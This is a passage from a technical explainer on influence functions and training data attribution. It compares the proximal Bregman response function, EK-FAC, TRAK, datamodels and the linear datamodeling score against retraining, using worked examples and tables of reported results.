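¼(w₁ − 1)² + ¼(w₂ − 1)²

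Both weights start at zero and follow gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. At time t, w₂ is 1 − e^(−t/2). Training stops when w₂ reaches 0.8, at about t = 3.22. The damping is 0.1.

Setting ε to −1/10 removes one of the (0, 1) examples. The gradient of that example's loss with respect to w₂ is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and the damped curvature is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The influence is 0.2/0.6 = 1/3, so the estimated change in w₂ is about −0.033.

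For the PBRF, write d for the change in w₂. The part of the objective that depends on d is

¼d² − (1/20)(d − 0.2)² + (1/20)d²

Setting its derivative to zero gives 0.5d = −0.02, so the change is −0.040.

Retraining from a cold start leaves only four examples to train w₂. Its distance from the target shrinks at a rate of 0.4 instead of 0.5, so after the same training time w₂ reaches only 0.724, a change of −0.076. A warm start that runs to convergence takes w₂ to 1, a change of +0.200. The table also shows the intermediate case, a warm start with the damping penalty, and the results of the same calculation with all five (0, 1) examples removed.

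| Method | Change in w₂, one example removed | Change in w₂, all five removed |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start, same training time | −0.076 | −0.8 |
| Warm start, to convergence | +0.200 | 0 |
| Warm start with damping penalty, to convergence | +0.160 | 0 |
| PBRF | −0.040 | −1.0 |
| Influence estimate | −0.033 | −0.167 |

With one example removed, the influence estimate is close to the PBRF and less than half the size of the cold-start change. The warm-start change, +0.200, has the opposite sign. It comes entirely from training for longer, because w₂ would have gone to 1 with the full dataset too, but it makes deleting an example whose target is 1 appear to raise the prediction towards 1. Here the influence estimate is a better guide than the warm start to what the example did.

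The example also shows why the five measured differences don't divide up the total mismatch. The sizes of the steps from one row to the next add up to about 0.52, but the cold start and the influence estimate are only about 0.04 apart because large differences in opposite directions cancel. The sum of the sizes is an upper limit on the mismatch and can be far above it.

Even the cold-start figure depends on a convention, namely what the summed loss is divided by. Setting ε to −1/10 leaves the sum of nine losses divided by ten. If the experimenter divided by nine instead, as an ordinary training run would, w₂ would learn slightly faster and the change would be −0.039, which is almost the same as the PBRF by coincidence.

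Removing all five examples produces a true warm-start gap. No remaining example depends on w₂, so every value of w₂ fits the data equally well. A cold start leaves w₂ at 0 and a warm start leaves it at 0.8, however long training runs.

The PBRF moves w₂ to −0.2, so the model predicts −0.2 where the target was 1. This is worse than the 0 predicted by a model trained without the removed examples. The cause is that each removed example appears twice in the objective, once in the middle term and once inside its own divergence. At ε = −1/n the two copies of its loss cancel, leaving only the tangent with its sign reversed. The tangent pushes the prediction away from the target with constant force, however bad the prediction gets. Usually the divergences of similar examples resist that push, but here no similar examples remain, so only the damping stops w₂.

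The result therefore depends heavily on λ. The change is −0.1/λ, so reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.01 would take it from −1.0 to −10. With one example removed, the same reduction moves the PBRF only from −0.040 to −0.049. *If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out*, an online forum post, reports that Roger Grosse, one of the researchers behind the PBRF, said the specific value of λ did not greatly affect the result. That is plausible for a single example with many similar ones around it, but it is not safe to assume for a group that contains all the evidence on some point.

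The influence estimate misses most of this. It multiplies its estimate for one removal by five, which gives −0.167. If k examples are removed, the estimate is −0.02k/0.6, while the PBRF is −0.02k/(0.6 − 0.1k). The PBRF's denominator shrinks because removing an example also removes its contribution to the curvature, which the estimate leaves out. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) identify the same omission in the general formula and add a term for the missing curvature. In this example, that term would reproduce the PBRF exactly.

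Choi and colleagues used the PBRF, rather than retraining, as the reference for their tests. But an estimate closer to the PBRF is not always closer to the result of retraining. With a damping of 0.1, the correction would move the estimate from −0.167 to −1.0, closer to the cold-start value of −0.8. With a damping of 0.01, it would move the estimate from about −0.2 to −10, much farther from the cold-start value.

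### Whether the PBRF is worth approximating

Nobody had asked the PBRF question before Bae and colleagues derived it from the formula. People took up influence functions to learn what a model would have been like without some of its data. From their point of view, the method still fails at its purpose, even though its estimates approximate the PBRF.

Wei and colleagues make the related criticism that the PBRF has a non-standard objective tailored to be closer to influence functions. The estimate is the tangent to the PBRF at ε = 0, so the two have to match for small enough changes. Their agreement shows that the response is nearly linear over the range that matters and that the solver has worked, but it cannot show that the PBRF measures anything we want to know about the training data.

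A commenter on the forum post also objects that learning an example and then unlearning it is not the same as never having learned it. In the two-weight model, unlearning the five examples takes w₂ to −0.2, whereas never learning them would have left it at 0.

Bae and colleagues reply that most uses of influence functions do not depend on exact retraining. Finding mislabelled data, for instance, only requires a ranking that puts the suspicious examples near the top. They tested this on MNIST by changing 10% of the labels and ranking each training image by its influence on itself. According to the forum post, the top 10% of the ranking contained about 60% of the mislabelled images, compared with the 10% expected from a random order.

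That result is useful, but it only weakly supports the wider claim. A mislabelled image usually has a large loss gradient, because the rest of the data pulls the model towards the correct label. Any score that grows with the gradient will tend to find such images, even if it is wrong about how one example affects the prediction on another. Linking a training passage to a chatbot's reply depends on estimating that effect correctly. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, which Bae and Grosse wrote with two colleagues, acknowledges that it is often unclear how tasks of this sort relate to predicting the effects of retraining.

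They also reply that retraining is a flawed standard because it mixes the effect of removing an example with the effect of training for longer. They call the longer training a nuisance and argue that, to the extent that it causes the mismatch, influence functions are more useful than retraining. The warm start in the two-weight model is a clear case of this problem. But the argument does not apply to a cold start that runs only for the original training time. That cold start still gives more than twice the estimated change.

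Wei and colleagues remove the nuisance without the PBRF, by comparing further training with and without the example. In the two-weight model, their method gives a drop in w₂ of at most 0.016, which then shrinks to zero as w₂ approaches 1 in both runs. The PBRF gives a drop of 0.040. Both are reasonable measures of how the finished model responds to losing the example, yet they differ by a factor of more than two even in a linear model.

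The PBRF is one defensible definition of a finished model's sensitivity to an example, but it doesn't necessarily reflect how much the example contributed during training. Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't rerun its training to measure contribution directly, so it makes sense for them to ask about sensitivity. A developer who wants to know whether leaving out some data would have prevented a behaviour is asking about contribution, and has no general reason to expect the PBRF to give the answer.

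The best reason to use the PBRF is to check influence calculations. Before it existed, researchers who improved the solver had no good way to tell whether the estimates had become more accurate, because the estimates' correlation with retraining also depended on the starting weights, the length of training and random noise. The PBRF is an exact quantity to compare the estimates against, and it is much easier to compute than full retraining.

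Claims about how the training data affected the model need evidence beyond these estimates. The forum post suggests using the estimates to form hypotheses about which changes to a dataset would alter a model's behaviour, since its author saw no strong evidence that they could reliably predict the effects. Bae and Grosse themselves returned to predicting the results of retraining in 2024, with a method that accounts for the course of training.

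### Distant minima and circuits that form during training

Both penalties in the proximal Bregman objective keep the solution near the trained model. If training without some of the data would have led to a very different minimum, the PBRF will generally not reach it. This can be an advantage when the change to the data is small. A network retrained without one photograph may end at distant weights only because the batches came in a different order, and the PBRF leaves out that noise. But if a group of examples systematically determines which minimum training reaches, the PBRF also leaves out the most important part of their effect.

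Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss the formation of complex circuits and the global rearrangement of a model's internal representations. A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that carry out an operation together. Induction heads, for example, let a language model copy patterns from earlier in a text.

The difficulty appears even in a tiny network whose output is uvx, where u and v are weights and x is the input. Both weights start near zero, and certain early examples cause them to grow to 1. Without those examples, u and v might have stayed near zero. Once both have reached 1, however, many other examples may depend on the product uv, and their divergences keep it near 1. The PBRF for removing the early examples could then be close to zero, even though they started the growth, because the objective does not account for when an example appeared in training.

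The influence estimate has another limitation that the PBRF does not share. Suppose u and v are both zero and we add an example that needs a larger output. Changing either weight alone leaves the output at zero, so both derivatives are zero, and so is the estimated influence. Raising both weights together would fit the example better. The PBRF keeps the network's full nonlinearity, so its solution could include that change if the example were weighted heavily enough to overcome the penalties.

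Grosse and colleagues make the same point about induction heads, which require several weight matrices to change together in a nonlinear way. They argue that the Gauss–Newton Hessian cannot model this because it treats the outputs as linear in the weights. They mention an alternative that avoids the linearization, but so far it works only for simple fully connected networks. It might bring the estimates closer to the PBRF, but it would still describe a response near the finished model. In their 2023 study, they checked their influence estimates against the PBRF but did not address how well the PBRF captures what happens in training.

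## How closely practical estimates match the proximal Bregman response

Bae and colleagues were the first to measure how close influence estimates come to the PBRF. They tested models ranging from logistic regression to a small transformer. For each model, they deleted 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time. After each deletion, they computed an influence estimate with LiSSA and trained the model under each objective in the series from cold-start retraining to the PBRF. The cold-start runs removed some random noise by reusing the original starting weights and, for the length of the original training, the original batch order.

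### Distances and correlations

Bae and colleagues measured each gap and error as the average distance between two models' outputs on the training data. For logistic regression, all five were zero to three decimal places. For ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network trained on a tenth of MNIST, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps were 4.4, 4.1 and 4.9, while linearization error was 0.001 and solver error was 0.002. The estimates matched the proximal Bregman response less closely for a two-layer transformer trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. Its three gaps were 57.9, 30.8 and 61.7, its linearization error was 5.0 and its solver error was 3.3. The two errors made up about 5% of the sum of all five measurements, compared with about 0.02% for ResNet-20.

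Small distances between the PBRF and the influence estimate are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem, because both stay close to the trained model and therefore to each other, even when the estimate is poor. If deleting an image changed an output by 0.001 under the PBRF and by −0.001 under the estimate, the distance would be only 0.002, although the estimate had the wrong sign.

Correlations avoid this problem. The table shows how strongly influence estimates of the change in test loss correlated with the changes under retraining and under the PBRF. All five networks were trained on a tenth of MNIST. The multilayer perceptron is fully connected, and the other four are convolutional.

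| Reference and measure | Multilayer perceptron | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG13 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBRF, Pearson | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| PBRF, Spearman | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Warm start, Pearson | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.51 | −0.28 | 0.02 |
| Warm start, Spearman | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.58 | −0.51 | 0.09 |
| Cold start, Pearson | −0.55 | −0.19 | −0.16 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
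| Cold start, Spearman | 0.01 | 0.12 | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.06 |

The estimates clearly match the PBRF much better than they match retraining. The individual retraining figures are too imprecise to interpret, because with 20 deletions two unrelated quantities would have a correlation of at least 0.44 in either direction about one time in twenty. The −0.55 for the multilayer perceptron may not be the real reversal it looks like, because an appendix to the same paper gives −0.10 for what appears to be the same comparison.

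Using random examples also made the retraining test hard to pass, because noise easily hides their small effects. The PBRF leaves out much of that noise, which probably explains part of the contrast in the table.

Agreement with the PBRF was also uneven. For LeNet, the Pearson correlation was 0.93 but the Spearman correlation was 0.52. These values suggest that the estimates identified a few images with large effects but ranked the rest poorly. With only 20 deletions, the true rank correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

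### What agreement with the PBRF tests

Agreement between an influence estimate and the PBRF is evidence only about the linearization and the solver. Both use the same trained weights and damping, so their agreement is not evidence that the damping is suitable or that a model trained without the example would have stayed near those weights.

In the two-weight example, a damping of 0.1 gave an estimate of −0.033 and a PBRF of −0.040 for one deletion. With a damping of 10, both would be about −0.0019 and agree to within 1%, because more damping keeps the weights closer to their trained values. But the change from cold-start retraining would still be −0.076, about 40 times as large.

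Bae and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they varied the damping for a multilayer perceptron on MNIST. More damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. Longer training narrowed the non-convergence gap. Removing a larger share of the data sharply increased linearization error and also widened the warm-start gap, so good agreement when a single example is removed does not hold when large groups are removed.

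One of their additional tests is more informative about retraining because it uses neither the damping penalty nor the Bregman divergence. They trained the model further with and without the example and measured the difference, a comparison that Wei and colleagues later refined. The table gives Pearson correlations between this difference and influence estimates for multilayer perceptrons on four datasets. The estimates used the full Hessian instead of the Gauss–Newton version. Concrete and Energy are small regression datasets, and FashionMNIST contains images of clothing.

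| Dataset | Ordinary warm start | Difference between two warm starts | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| MNIST | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

Subtracting the effect of longer training recovered much of the agreement, which supports the argument that longer training confounds the usual test. It also shows that the estimates contain information about how a finished model responds to further training without an example. Both runs still begin at the trained weights, so the test does not measure how well the estimates predict the result of training from a cold start.

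### How EK-FAC approximates the curvature

LiSSA has to run again for every query, which takes too much computation for a large language model. Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC) instead approximates the Gauss–Newton Hessian once per model, in a form that is easy to invert. Each query then needs only a few matrix multiplications.

It first treats the network's layers as independent by setting to zero every matrix entry that links weights in different layers. This ignores how a change in one layer can offset a change in another. For example, in a tiny network whose output is uvx, with u and v both equal to 1, raising u and lowering v by the same small amount leaves the output almost unchanged, so the true Gauss–Newton curvature in that direction is zero. If u and v are in separate layers, the approximation gives that direction a curvature of x² under squared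 error.

Within a layer, EK-FAC uses the structure of the gradient. On a single input, the gradient of the layer's weights is the product of two shorter vectors: a, the activations entering the layer, and s, the gradient at the layer's outputs. For a language model with the usual loss, the layer's block of the Gauss–Newton Hessian is

G = average of (aaᵀ) ⊗ (ssᵀ)

The symbol ⊗ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. To obtain this matrix, one computes s using words sampled from the model's own predictions in place of the actual next words. The next approximation replaces the average of the products with the product of the averages:

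G ≈ A ⊗ S, where A = average of aaᵀ and S = average of ssᵀ

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has a trillion entries, while A and S together have two million. But the approximation does not account for whether large activations and large gradients occur on the same examples. Suppose a and s are single numbers and there are two examples. If both numbers are 2 on one example and 0 on the other, the true average of a²s² is 8. If a is 2 only on the first example and s is 2 only on the second, with both 0 otherwise, the true average is 0. In both cases, the product of the averages of a² and s² is 4.

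The method described so far is K-FAC. EK-FAC partly corrects its eigenvalues by keeping the eigenvectors of A ⊗ S but measuring the actual mean squared gradient along each one. In the two cases above, it would recover 8 and 0. In a real layer, the eigenvectors may also be wrong, and EK-FAC cannot rotate them. It also still omits any curvature that links two eigenvectors.

To invert the result, EK-FAC writes the query's gradient v in terms of these directions, divides each component by its damped eigenvalue, and converts back:

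(G + λI)⁻¹ v ≈ Q(Λ + λI)⁻¹Qᵀ v

Q contains the directions, and Λ contains the corrected eigenvalues. Grosse and colleagues set each layer's λ to a tenth of that layer's average eigenvalue.

In a language model, the gradient for a passage is the sum of the gradients for its tokens, which are words or word fragments. Grosse and colleagues computed A and S as if the tokens were independent but used the summed gradients to correct the eigenvalues. Their method therefore accounts for dependence between tokens when measuring the curvature along each direction, but not when choosing the directions.

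### The 2023 validation

Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against the PBRF rather than against retraining. Retraining a large language model for each deletion would have taken too much compute, and they agreed with Bae and colleagues that it was the wrong reference anyway. They started with small multilayer perceptrons on regression and image datasets and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. In each test, they computed the influence of 500 random training examples on one test example and correlated the estimates with the PBRF, which they optimised to convergence. They averaged the results over ten repetitions with different test examples. This made the validation considerably more precise than the earlier one with 20 deletions.

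EK-FAC's estimates correlated with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA's, and both methods did better than a simple dot product of gradients, which ignores curvature. EK-FAC was also orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA when there were several queries.

Grosse and colleagues then repeated the test on a language model with 810 million parameters, using five queries, including the chatbot's reply about being shut down and others about inflation and the Canadian prime minister. The three methods ranked in the same order. But the PBRF is hard to compute for a model of this size, so they approximated it with a large number of training steps and were not confident that the solution was accurate. The correlations for the language model are therefore between two approximations.

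"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" did not compare estimates with the PBRF for its larger models, which had 6.4, 22 and 52 billion parameters. The calculation was also most approximate for the 52-billion-parameter model. EK-FAC stores eigenvectors and eigenvalues alongside the weights, which adds 5.25 numbers per weight for a layer with four times as many outputs as inputs. To save memory in the largest models, the researchers split each layer's curvature matrix into smaller blocks and ignored the links between blocks.

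At every size, they counted only the weights in the multilayer-perceptron layers, which process each token separately. They treated the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed. The attention layers hold a minority of the weights, but the scores omit any influence that passes through them. Comparing the scores with a PBRF that also holds these weights fixed would not reveal the omission.

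They did check one approximation on the 52-billion-parameter model. To process many queries at once, they compressed each query's gradient after multiplying it by the inverse curvature. The compressed and uncompressed gradients gave almost the same scores. This supports the compression but not the curvature estimate, because both sets of scores used the same estimate.

Even for the smaller model, the validation measures correlation over 500 random passages, whereas the study's conclusions about language models mostly concern the few highest-scoring passages among millions. A method could correlate well with the PBRF over the random sample and still rank the wrong passages at the top. A stronger test would compute the PBRF for some of the top-ranked passages and for others that the method ranked lower.

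### Whether better curvature estimates predict retraining better

Matching LiSSA is weak evidence of accuracy if LiSSA itself is inaccurate. Several groups have since tested whether a more accurate calculation also predicts the results of retraining better. They mostly use the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs of models retrained on many random subsets of the data.

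*Better Hessians Matter* compares the full Hessian with each successive approximation on small networks that classify 8-by-8-pixel images of digits. The reference for each setting took about 5,000 retrainings. More accurate curvature generally gave a higher LDS. The full Hessian did at least as well as the Gauss–Newton version, followed by the version that treats layers as independent, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. The table shows how much each step contributed to the total drop in LDS from the full Hessian to K-FAC, for an eight-layer network at three training lengths.

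| Approximation step | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the Hessian with Gauss–Newton | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Treating layers as independent | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Using Kronecker-factored directions | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| Leaving the eigenvalues uncorrected | 18% | 24% | 39% |

The most harmful step varied. Uncorrected eigenvalues were often the largest source of error in the curvature, but by 1,000 epochs, treating layers as independent had reduced predictive accuracy more. EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction addresses only the last row, so the losses in the other rows remain.

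The two standards conflict in the first row. The Gauss–Newton Hessian is the exact curvature for the PBRF, and Bae and colleagues found that switching to the full Hessian lowered the rank correlation with the PBRF on all four datasets they tested. Early in training, however, the full Hessian predicted retraining considerably better than the Gauss–Newton Hessian did. The difference nearly disappeared after long training, when the two matrices were almost the same.

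These experiments used tiny networks and no damping. The researchers discarded directions whose curvature was below 0.0001 in absolute value and did not test other cutoffs. They caution that the ordering may not hold for larger models or transformers.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, tested larger networks with a solver called ASTRA. It starts from the EK-FAC estimate and improves it with steps like LiSSA's, using the EK-FAC matrix to rescale each step. Where EK-FAC is roughly accurate, the rescaling helps ASTRA converge about as fast in flat directions as in steep ones. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps.

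ASTRA's influence estimates had an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and often reached 0.6 when Wang and colleagues averaged them over several trained models. The settings included GPT-2, an early language model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. ASTRA predicted the effects of retraining better than EK-FAC in almost every setting. The largest gain was on ResNet-9, a convolutional network, where the averaged ASTRA estimates scored 0.6 and EK-FAC scored 0.25. EK-FAC needs extra assumptions for convolutional layers, so the gain is likely to be smaller for other architectures. On FashionMNIST, ASTRA's advantage became much larger only after averaging, which suggests that an accurate solver does not help much when the main problem is that training can end at different solutions.

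Wang and colleagues traced much of the benefit to directions of low curvature. The LDS fell when they restricted the estimates to high-curvature directions. Stopping an iterative solver early makes the estimates less accurate in the low-curvature directions. Stopping after J steps adds roughly 1/(αJ) to the damping, where α is the scaling constant in LiSSA. For their multilayer perceptrons, Bae and colleagues ran 5,000 steps with α no larger than 0.1, which added at least 0.002 to a nominal damping of 0.001. Their high correlations with the PBRF were not very sensitive to the extra damping, but predictions of retraining may be.

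The evidence is less consistent for language models trained from scratch. *Under the Influence* tests whether each method retrieves training sentences containing a grammatical construction or fact that the model learned from them. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical constructions. TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients, did best on facts, and the method without curvature was consistently the weakest. Correcting K-FAC's eigenvalues did not clearly help, although it had improved the prediction of retraining in the small digit networks. The two results are compatible because a method can find relevant sentences without accurately estimating their effects.

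Recent methods for language models also introduce approximations that the 2023 validation did not cover. *LoRIF* identifies training gradients as a separate bottleneck, because they must be stored or recomputed for each new search. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) compresses the stored gradients to avoid recomputing them. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, takes the PBRF as the quantity that influence functions approximate and uses damped EK-FAC, but it normalises the scores to keep sentences with large gradients from dominating. This changes the ranking, so even a perfect match between EK-FAC and the PBRF would not validate the final list of sentences.

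## Experiments that remove groups of training examples

The linear datamodeling score comes from experiments that remove many training examples at once. Researchers began removing groups largely because the effect of removing one example is hard to measure. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) points out that changing only the random seed can produce models that behave quite differently, and that no score for the training data can explain those differences.

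Suppose changing the random seed typically shifts a network's output on some query by 0.05, while deleting one example shifts it by 0.001. An experimenter would need about 5,000 runs with the example and 5,000 without it to reduce the random error to the size of the effect. If 100 similar examples each have that effect and the effects add up, removing all of them shifts the output by 0.1, which a few runs can detect.

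Linearization error grows with the size of the change to the training set. The estimate for a group is normally the sum of the estimates for its members, so group experiments also test whether the effects of individual examples are additive.

### Large groups in logistic regression

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, studied group removal with logistic regression, where random seeds do not matter because the model is convex. On each of five datasets, they formed up to 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training data. Some groups were random, and others shared a feature value or came from the same cluster. Most consisted of examples with strongly positive or strongly negative influence on one of six test examples. They favoured groups whose removal would change the model a lot because they wanted to make the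 approximation fail.

They then retrained the model without each group. The estimates ranked the real effects very well, with Spearman correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but they were often far from the right size. They were usually too small. For groups whose removal lowered the loss on the test example, they were too large, probably because the loss flattens out as a prediction improves and so drops less than a linear estimate suggests.

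Koh and colleagues traced most of the error to the change in curvature when a group is removed, which the influence formula leaves out. They recalculated the curvature without the group and took one Newton step, which moves to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to the loss. The resulting predictions were close to the real effects on most datasets, but this method requires solving a new system of equations for every group.

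If k identical examples, each with leverage v, are removed from a linear regression, the actual change in a prediction is the sum of their influence estimates divided by 1 − kv. Setting k to 1 gives Cook's correction for a single deletion.

The divisor can differ between groups, so the estimates can rank groups in the wrong order. Suppose ten copies of one example each have a leverage of 0.09 and an estimated effect of 1. The estimates add up to 10, but removing all ten copies has a real effect of 10/(1 − 0.9), or 100. Ten copies of another example, taken from a larger cluster, each have a leverage of 0.01 and an estimated effect of 2. Their estimates add up to 20, and the real effect is 20/(1 − 0.1), or about 22. The estimates therefore rank the second group higher, although removing it has less than a quarter of the effect of removing the first.

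Koh and colleagues built artificial datasets with the same kind of problem. In one, the influence estimate and the Newton step sometimes had opposite signs. They could not fully explain why the estimates did so much better on real data. The estimates may have done better partly because the largest groups were a hundred times the size of the smallest, so a method could get a good correlation just by getting the signs right and giving larger groups larger scores.

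Correlations were lower for one set of naturally occurring groups. In MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, 380 crowdworkers wrote the examples. The Spearman correlation between the estimated and actual effects of removing one worker's examples ranged from 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of the test sentences. The estimates are still accurate enough to be useful, but they come from a convex model, and Koh and colleagues left open whether the results would hold for neural networks.

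### Datamodels

*Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) estimated the effect of each training example in networks more directly, using a very large number of real training runs instead of an influence formula.

They trained 300,000 small convolutional networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, at about 17 seconds per network. For every test image, they recorded each network's margin, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong class. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts the margin from which training images were in the half:

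predicted margin = b + sum of wᵢ over the training images included

The weight wᵢ is the contribution of training image i, and b is a constant. A penalty on the weights pushes most of them to zero. The fitted function is called a datamodel.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the datamodels on new random halves of the training set, training 100 networks on each half and averaging their margins. The Pearson correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.99. That figure pools many test images, so it partly reflects differences in how easy the images are, but the relationship also held for individual images. The datamodels also predicted the effects of removing groups of 10 to 1,280 images that were selected rather than random. Predicted and actual effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, again pooled over test images.

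These results show that a simple sum can predict the average output of a deep network. If summed influence scores predict badly in the same setting, the error probably comes mainly from the scores rather than from adding them.

In the same paper, Ilyas and colleagues compared datamodels with other methods, including influence scores, for finding small sets of training images whose removal would make networks misclassify a given test image. Using datamodels, they found sets of fewer than 40 images for a fifth of the test images they tried. The best of the other methods needed more than 600.

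### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues turned this kind of experiment into a test for any attribution method, the LDS. Calculating it for one query takes four steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all the same size.
2. Train models on each subset and average their outputs on the query.
3. Predict each subset's output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
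4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

For example, suppose a method gives four training examples, A, B, C and D, scores of 5, 2, 1 and −3 for some query. There are six ways to choose two of them.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Average output after training | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 7 | 1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| A, C | 6 | 2 | 1.6 | 1 |
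| B, C | 3 | 3 | 0.7 | 4 |
| A, D | 2 | 4 | 0.9 | 3 |
| B, D | −1 | 5 | 0.2 | 5 |
| C, D | −2 | 6 | 0.1 | 6 |

Two neighbouring pairs are in the wrong order, so the Spearman correlation is 0.89. Like the correlations in earlier tests, the LDS does not measure errors of scale. The LDS for a test set is the average of the scores for its queries.

The LDS is closely related to the single-deletion tests. If effects were exactly additive, the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual outputs, taken over all subsets of a given size, would equal the Pearson correlation between the estimated and true effects of the individual examples. The LDS uses rank correlation, so the match would only be approximate, but an experimenter can still learn how good the individual scores are without measuring any individual effect. The LDS also covers all the training examples, whereas Basu and colleagues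 tested only a few dozen chosen for their high estimates.

Park and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 random halves of the training set and averaged the LDS over 2,000 test examples. This takes 500 training runs, far fewer than fitting datamodels requires. Averaging over five models leaves some noise, so even perfect scores would have an LDS somewhat below 1.

### TRAK and the scores of influence functions

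Park and colleagues proposed TRAK to match datamodels with far fewer training runs. TRAK treats the network's output as linear in its weights, which turns the problem into a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients. It then uses a random projection to compress each gradient from millions of numbers to a few thousand random combinations of them. It scores the examples with a simplified form of a standard approximation to leave-one-out retraining for logistic regression. Finally, it averages over several networks, each trained on a random half of the data, and shrinks small scores to zero.

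On CIFAR-10, TRAK had an LDS of 0.355 with 100 separately trained networks and 0.329 with only five networks and 20 saved checkpoints from each. Influence functions did much worse on the same benchmark. Park and colleagues also compared each method's scores with datamodel weights, using only training images whose weights were nonzero. The average Spearman correlation was 0.26 for TRAK, 0.03 for influence functions and −0.03 for random scores.

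Removing TRAK's high-scoring examples also affected a model that matches images with captions. When Park and colleagues removed the 400 highest-scoring training examples for a given image-caption pair, less than 0.5% of the data, and retrained the model, the similarity it assigned to the pair fell by 0.36 on average. Removing the 400 examples most similar to the pair lowered it by only 0.11.

Park and colleagues note that TRAK's formula for a single network can also be derived as an influence function with the Gauss–Newton Hessian. The two methods in their comparison therefore differ mainly in how they calculate and average the scores, so the comparison does not show that influence functions in general cannot predict retraining.

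Later influence estimates have done better, including the averaged ASTRA estimates, which reached an LDS of 0.6 in 2025. That score is not directly comparable with TRAK's 0.355 because the training set-ups differ. It is much higher than the near-zero agreement with datamodels in 2023, but still far too low to reliably predict the effect of removing any particular group.

### Which of TRAK's approximations distort the scores

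*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyses TRAK's approximations mathematically. It concludes that TRAK does not preserve exact rankings, although an earlier version of the paper was titled *Imperfect Influence, Preserved Rankings*. TRAK can still preserve the separation between examples with strong influence and examples with weak influence.

The analysis compares two extreme cases. In one, the test example is identical to the training example being removed, so the influence should be large. In the other, the test example is independent of the training data. Let n be the number of training examples and B the length of the weight vector of the model assumed to have generated the data. Up to constants and slowly growing factors, the true influence is about B²/n in the identical case and at most about B/n in the independent case. The first is therefore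 larger by a factor of at least about B, which is assumed to be large.

In both cases, treating the output as linear causes an error about as large as the influence itself. So the scores can be badly wrong in size, but the gap remains. The leave-one-out approximation adds an error smaller by a factor of about √n, which hardly matters.

The random projection does more damage. Reducing the gradients from d dimensions to k can shrink the influence of an identical example by a factor of about k/d, but that of an independent example by only about √(k/d). If k is 1% of d, these factors are 1/100 and 1/10. The ratio between the two influences falls from B to about B√(k/d), so the identical example stands out only if k is much larger than d/B².

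Tong and colleagues checked this in a simulated classification problem with 200 weights. The table shows the ratio of the 5th percentile of influence for identical examples to the 95th percentile for independent ones. A ratio above 1 means the two groups are clearly separated.

| Calculation | Identical, 5th percentile | Independent, 95th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact retraining | 0.111 | 0.067 | 1.66 |
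| Linear outputs | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| Adding the leave-one-out approximation | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| Adding projection to 75% of dimensions | 0.135 | 0.096 | 1.42 |
| Projection to 50% | 0.081 | 0.073 | 1.11 |
| Projection to 25% | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.89 |
| Projection to 10% | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.42 |

In practice, researchers project to a far smaller share of the dimensions. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026), for instance, uses 20,480 dimensions for TRAK on CIFAR-10. For a network with 10 million weights, that would be about 0.2% of the dimensions, and the condition would require B² to be much larger than about 500. Nobody can check this for a real image classifier, because B belongs to a true model that may not exist.

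The main theorems also require fewer weights than training examples, a training loss with well-behaved curvature near its minimum, and a model trained to that minimum. Most deep networks violate at least the first condition. Tong and colleagues saw similar behaviour in experiments on CIFAR-10, which is some evidence that the conclusions hold beyond the conditions of the proofs. But telling a copy of the test example from an unrelated example is easy. For training examples between these extremes, influence is proportional to their correlation with the test example, so those only loosely related to it may be impossible to tell from unrelated ones.

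### Redundant and complementary examples

The effects of removing training examples one at a time don't add up to the effect of removing them together when the examples are redundant or depend on each other. Suppose a model answers a question correctly as long as its training data contains at least one of two copies of a passage. Deleting either copy alone changes nothing, so the individual effects add up to 0, but deleting both makes the model answer incorrectly, an effect of 1. If the answer instead requires two different passages, deleting either one has an effect of 1, so the individual effects add up to 2, but deleting both also has an effect of 1.

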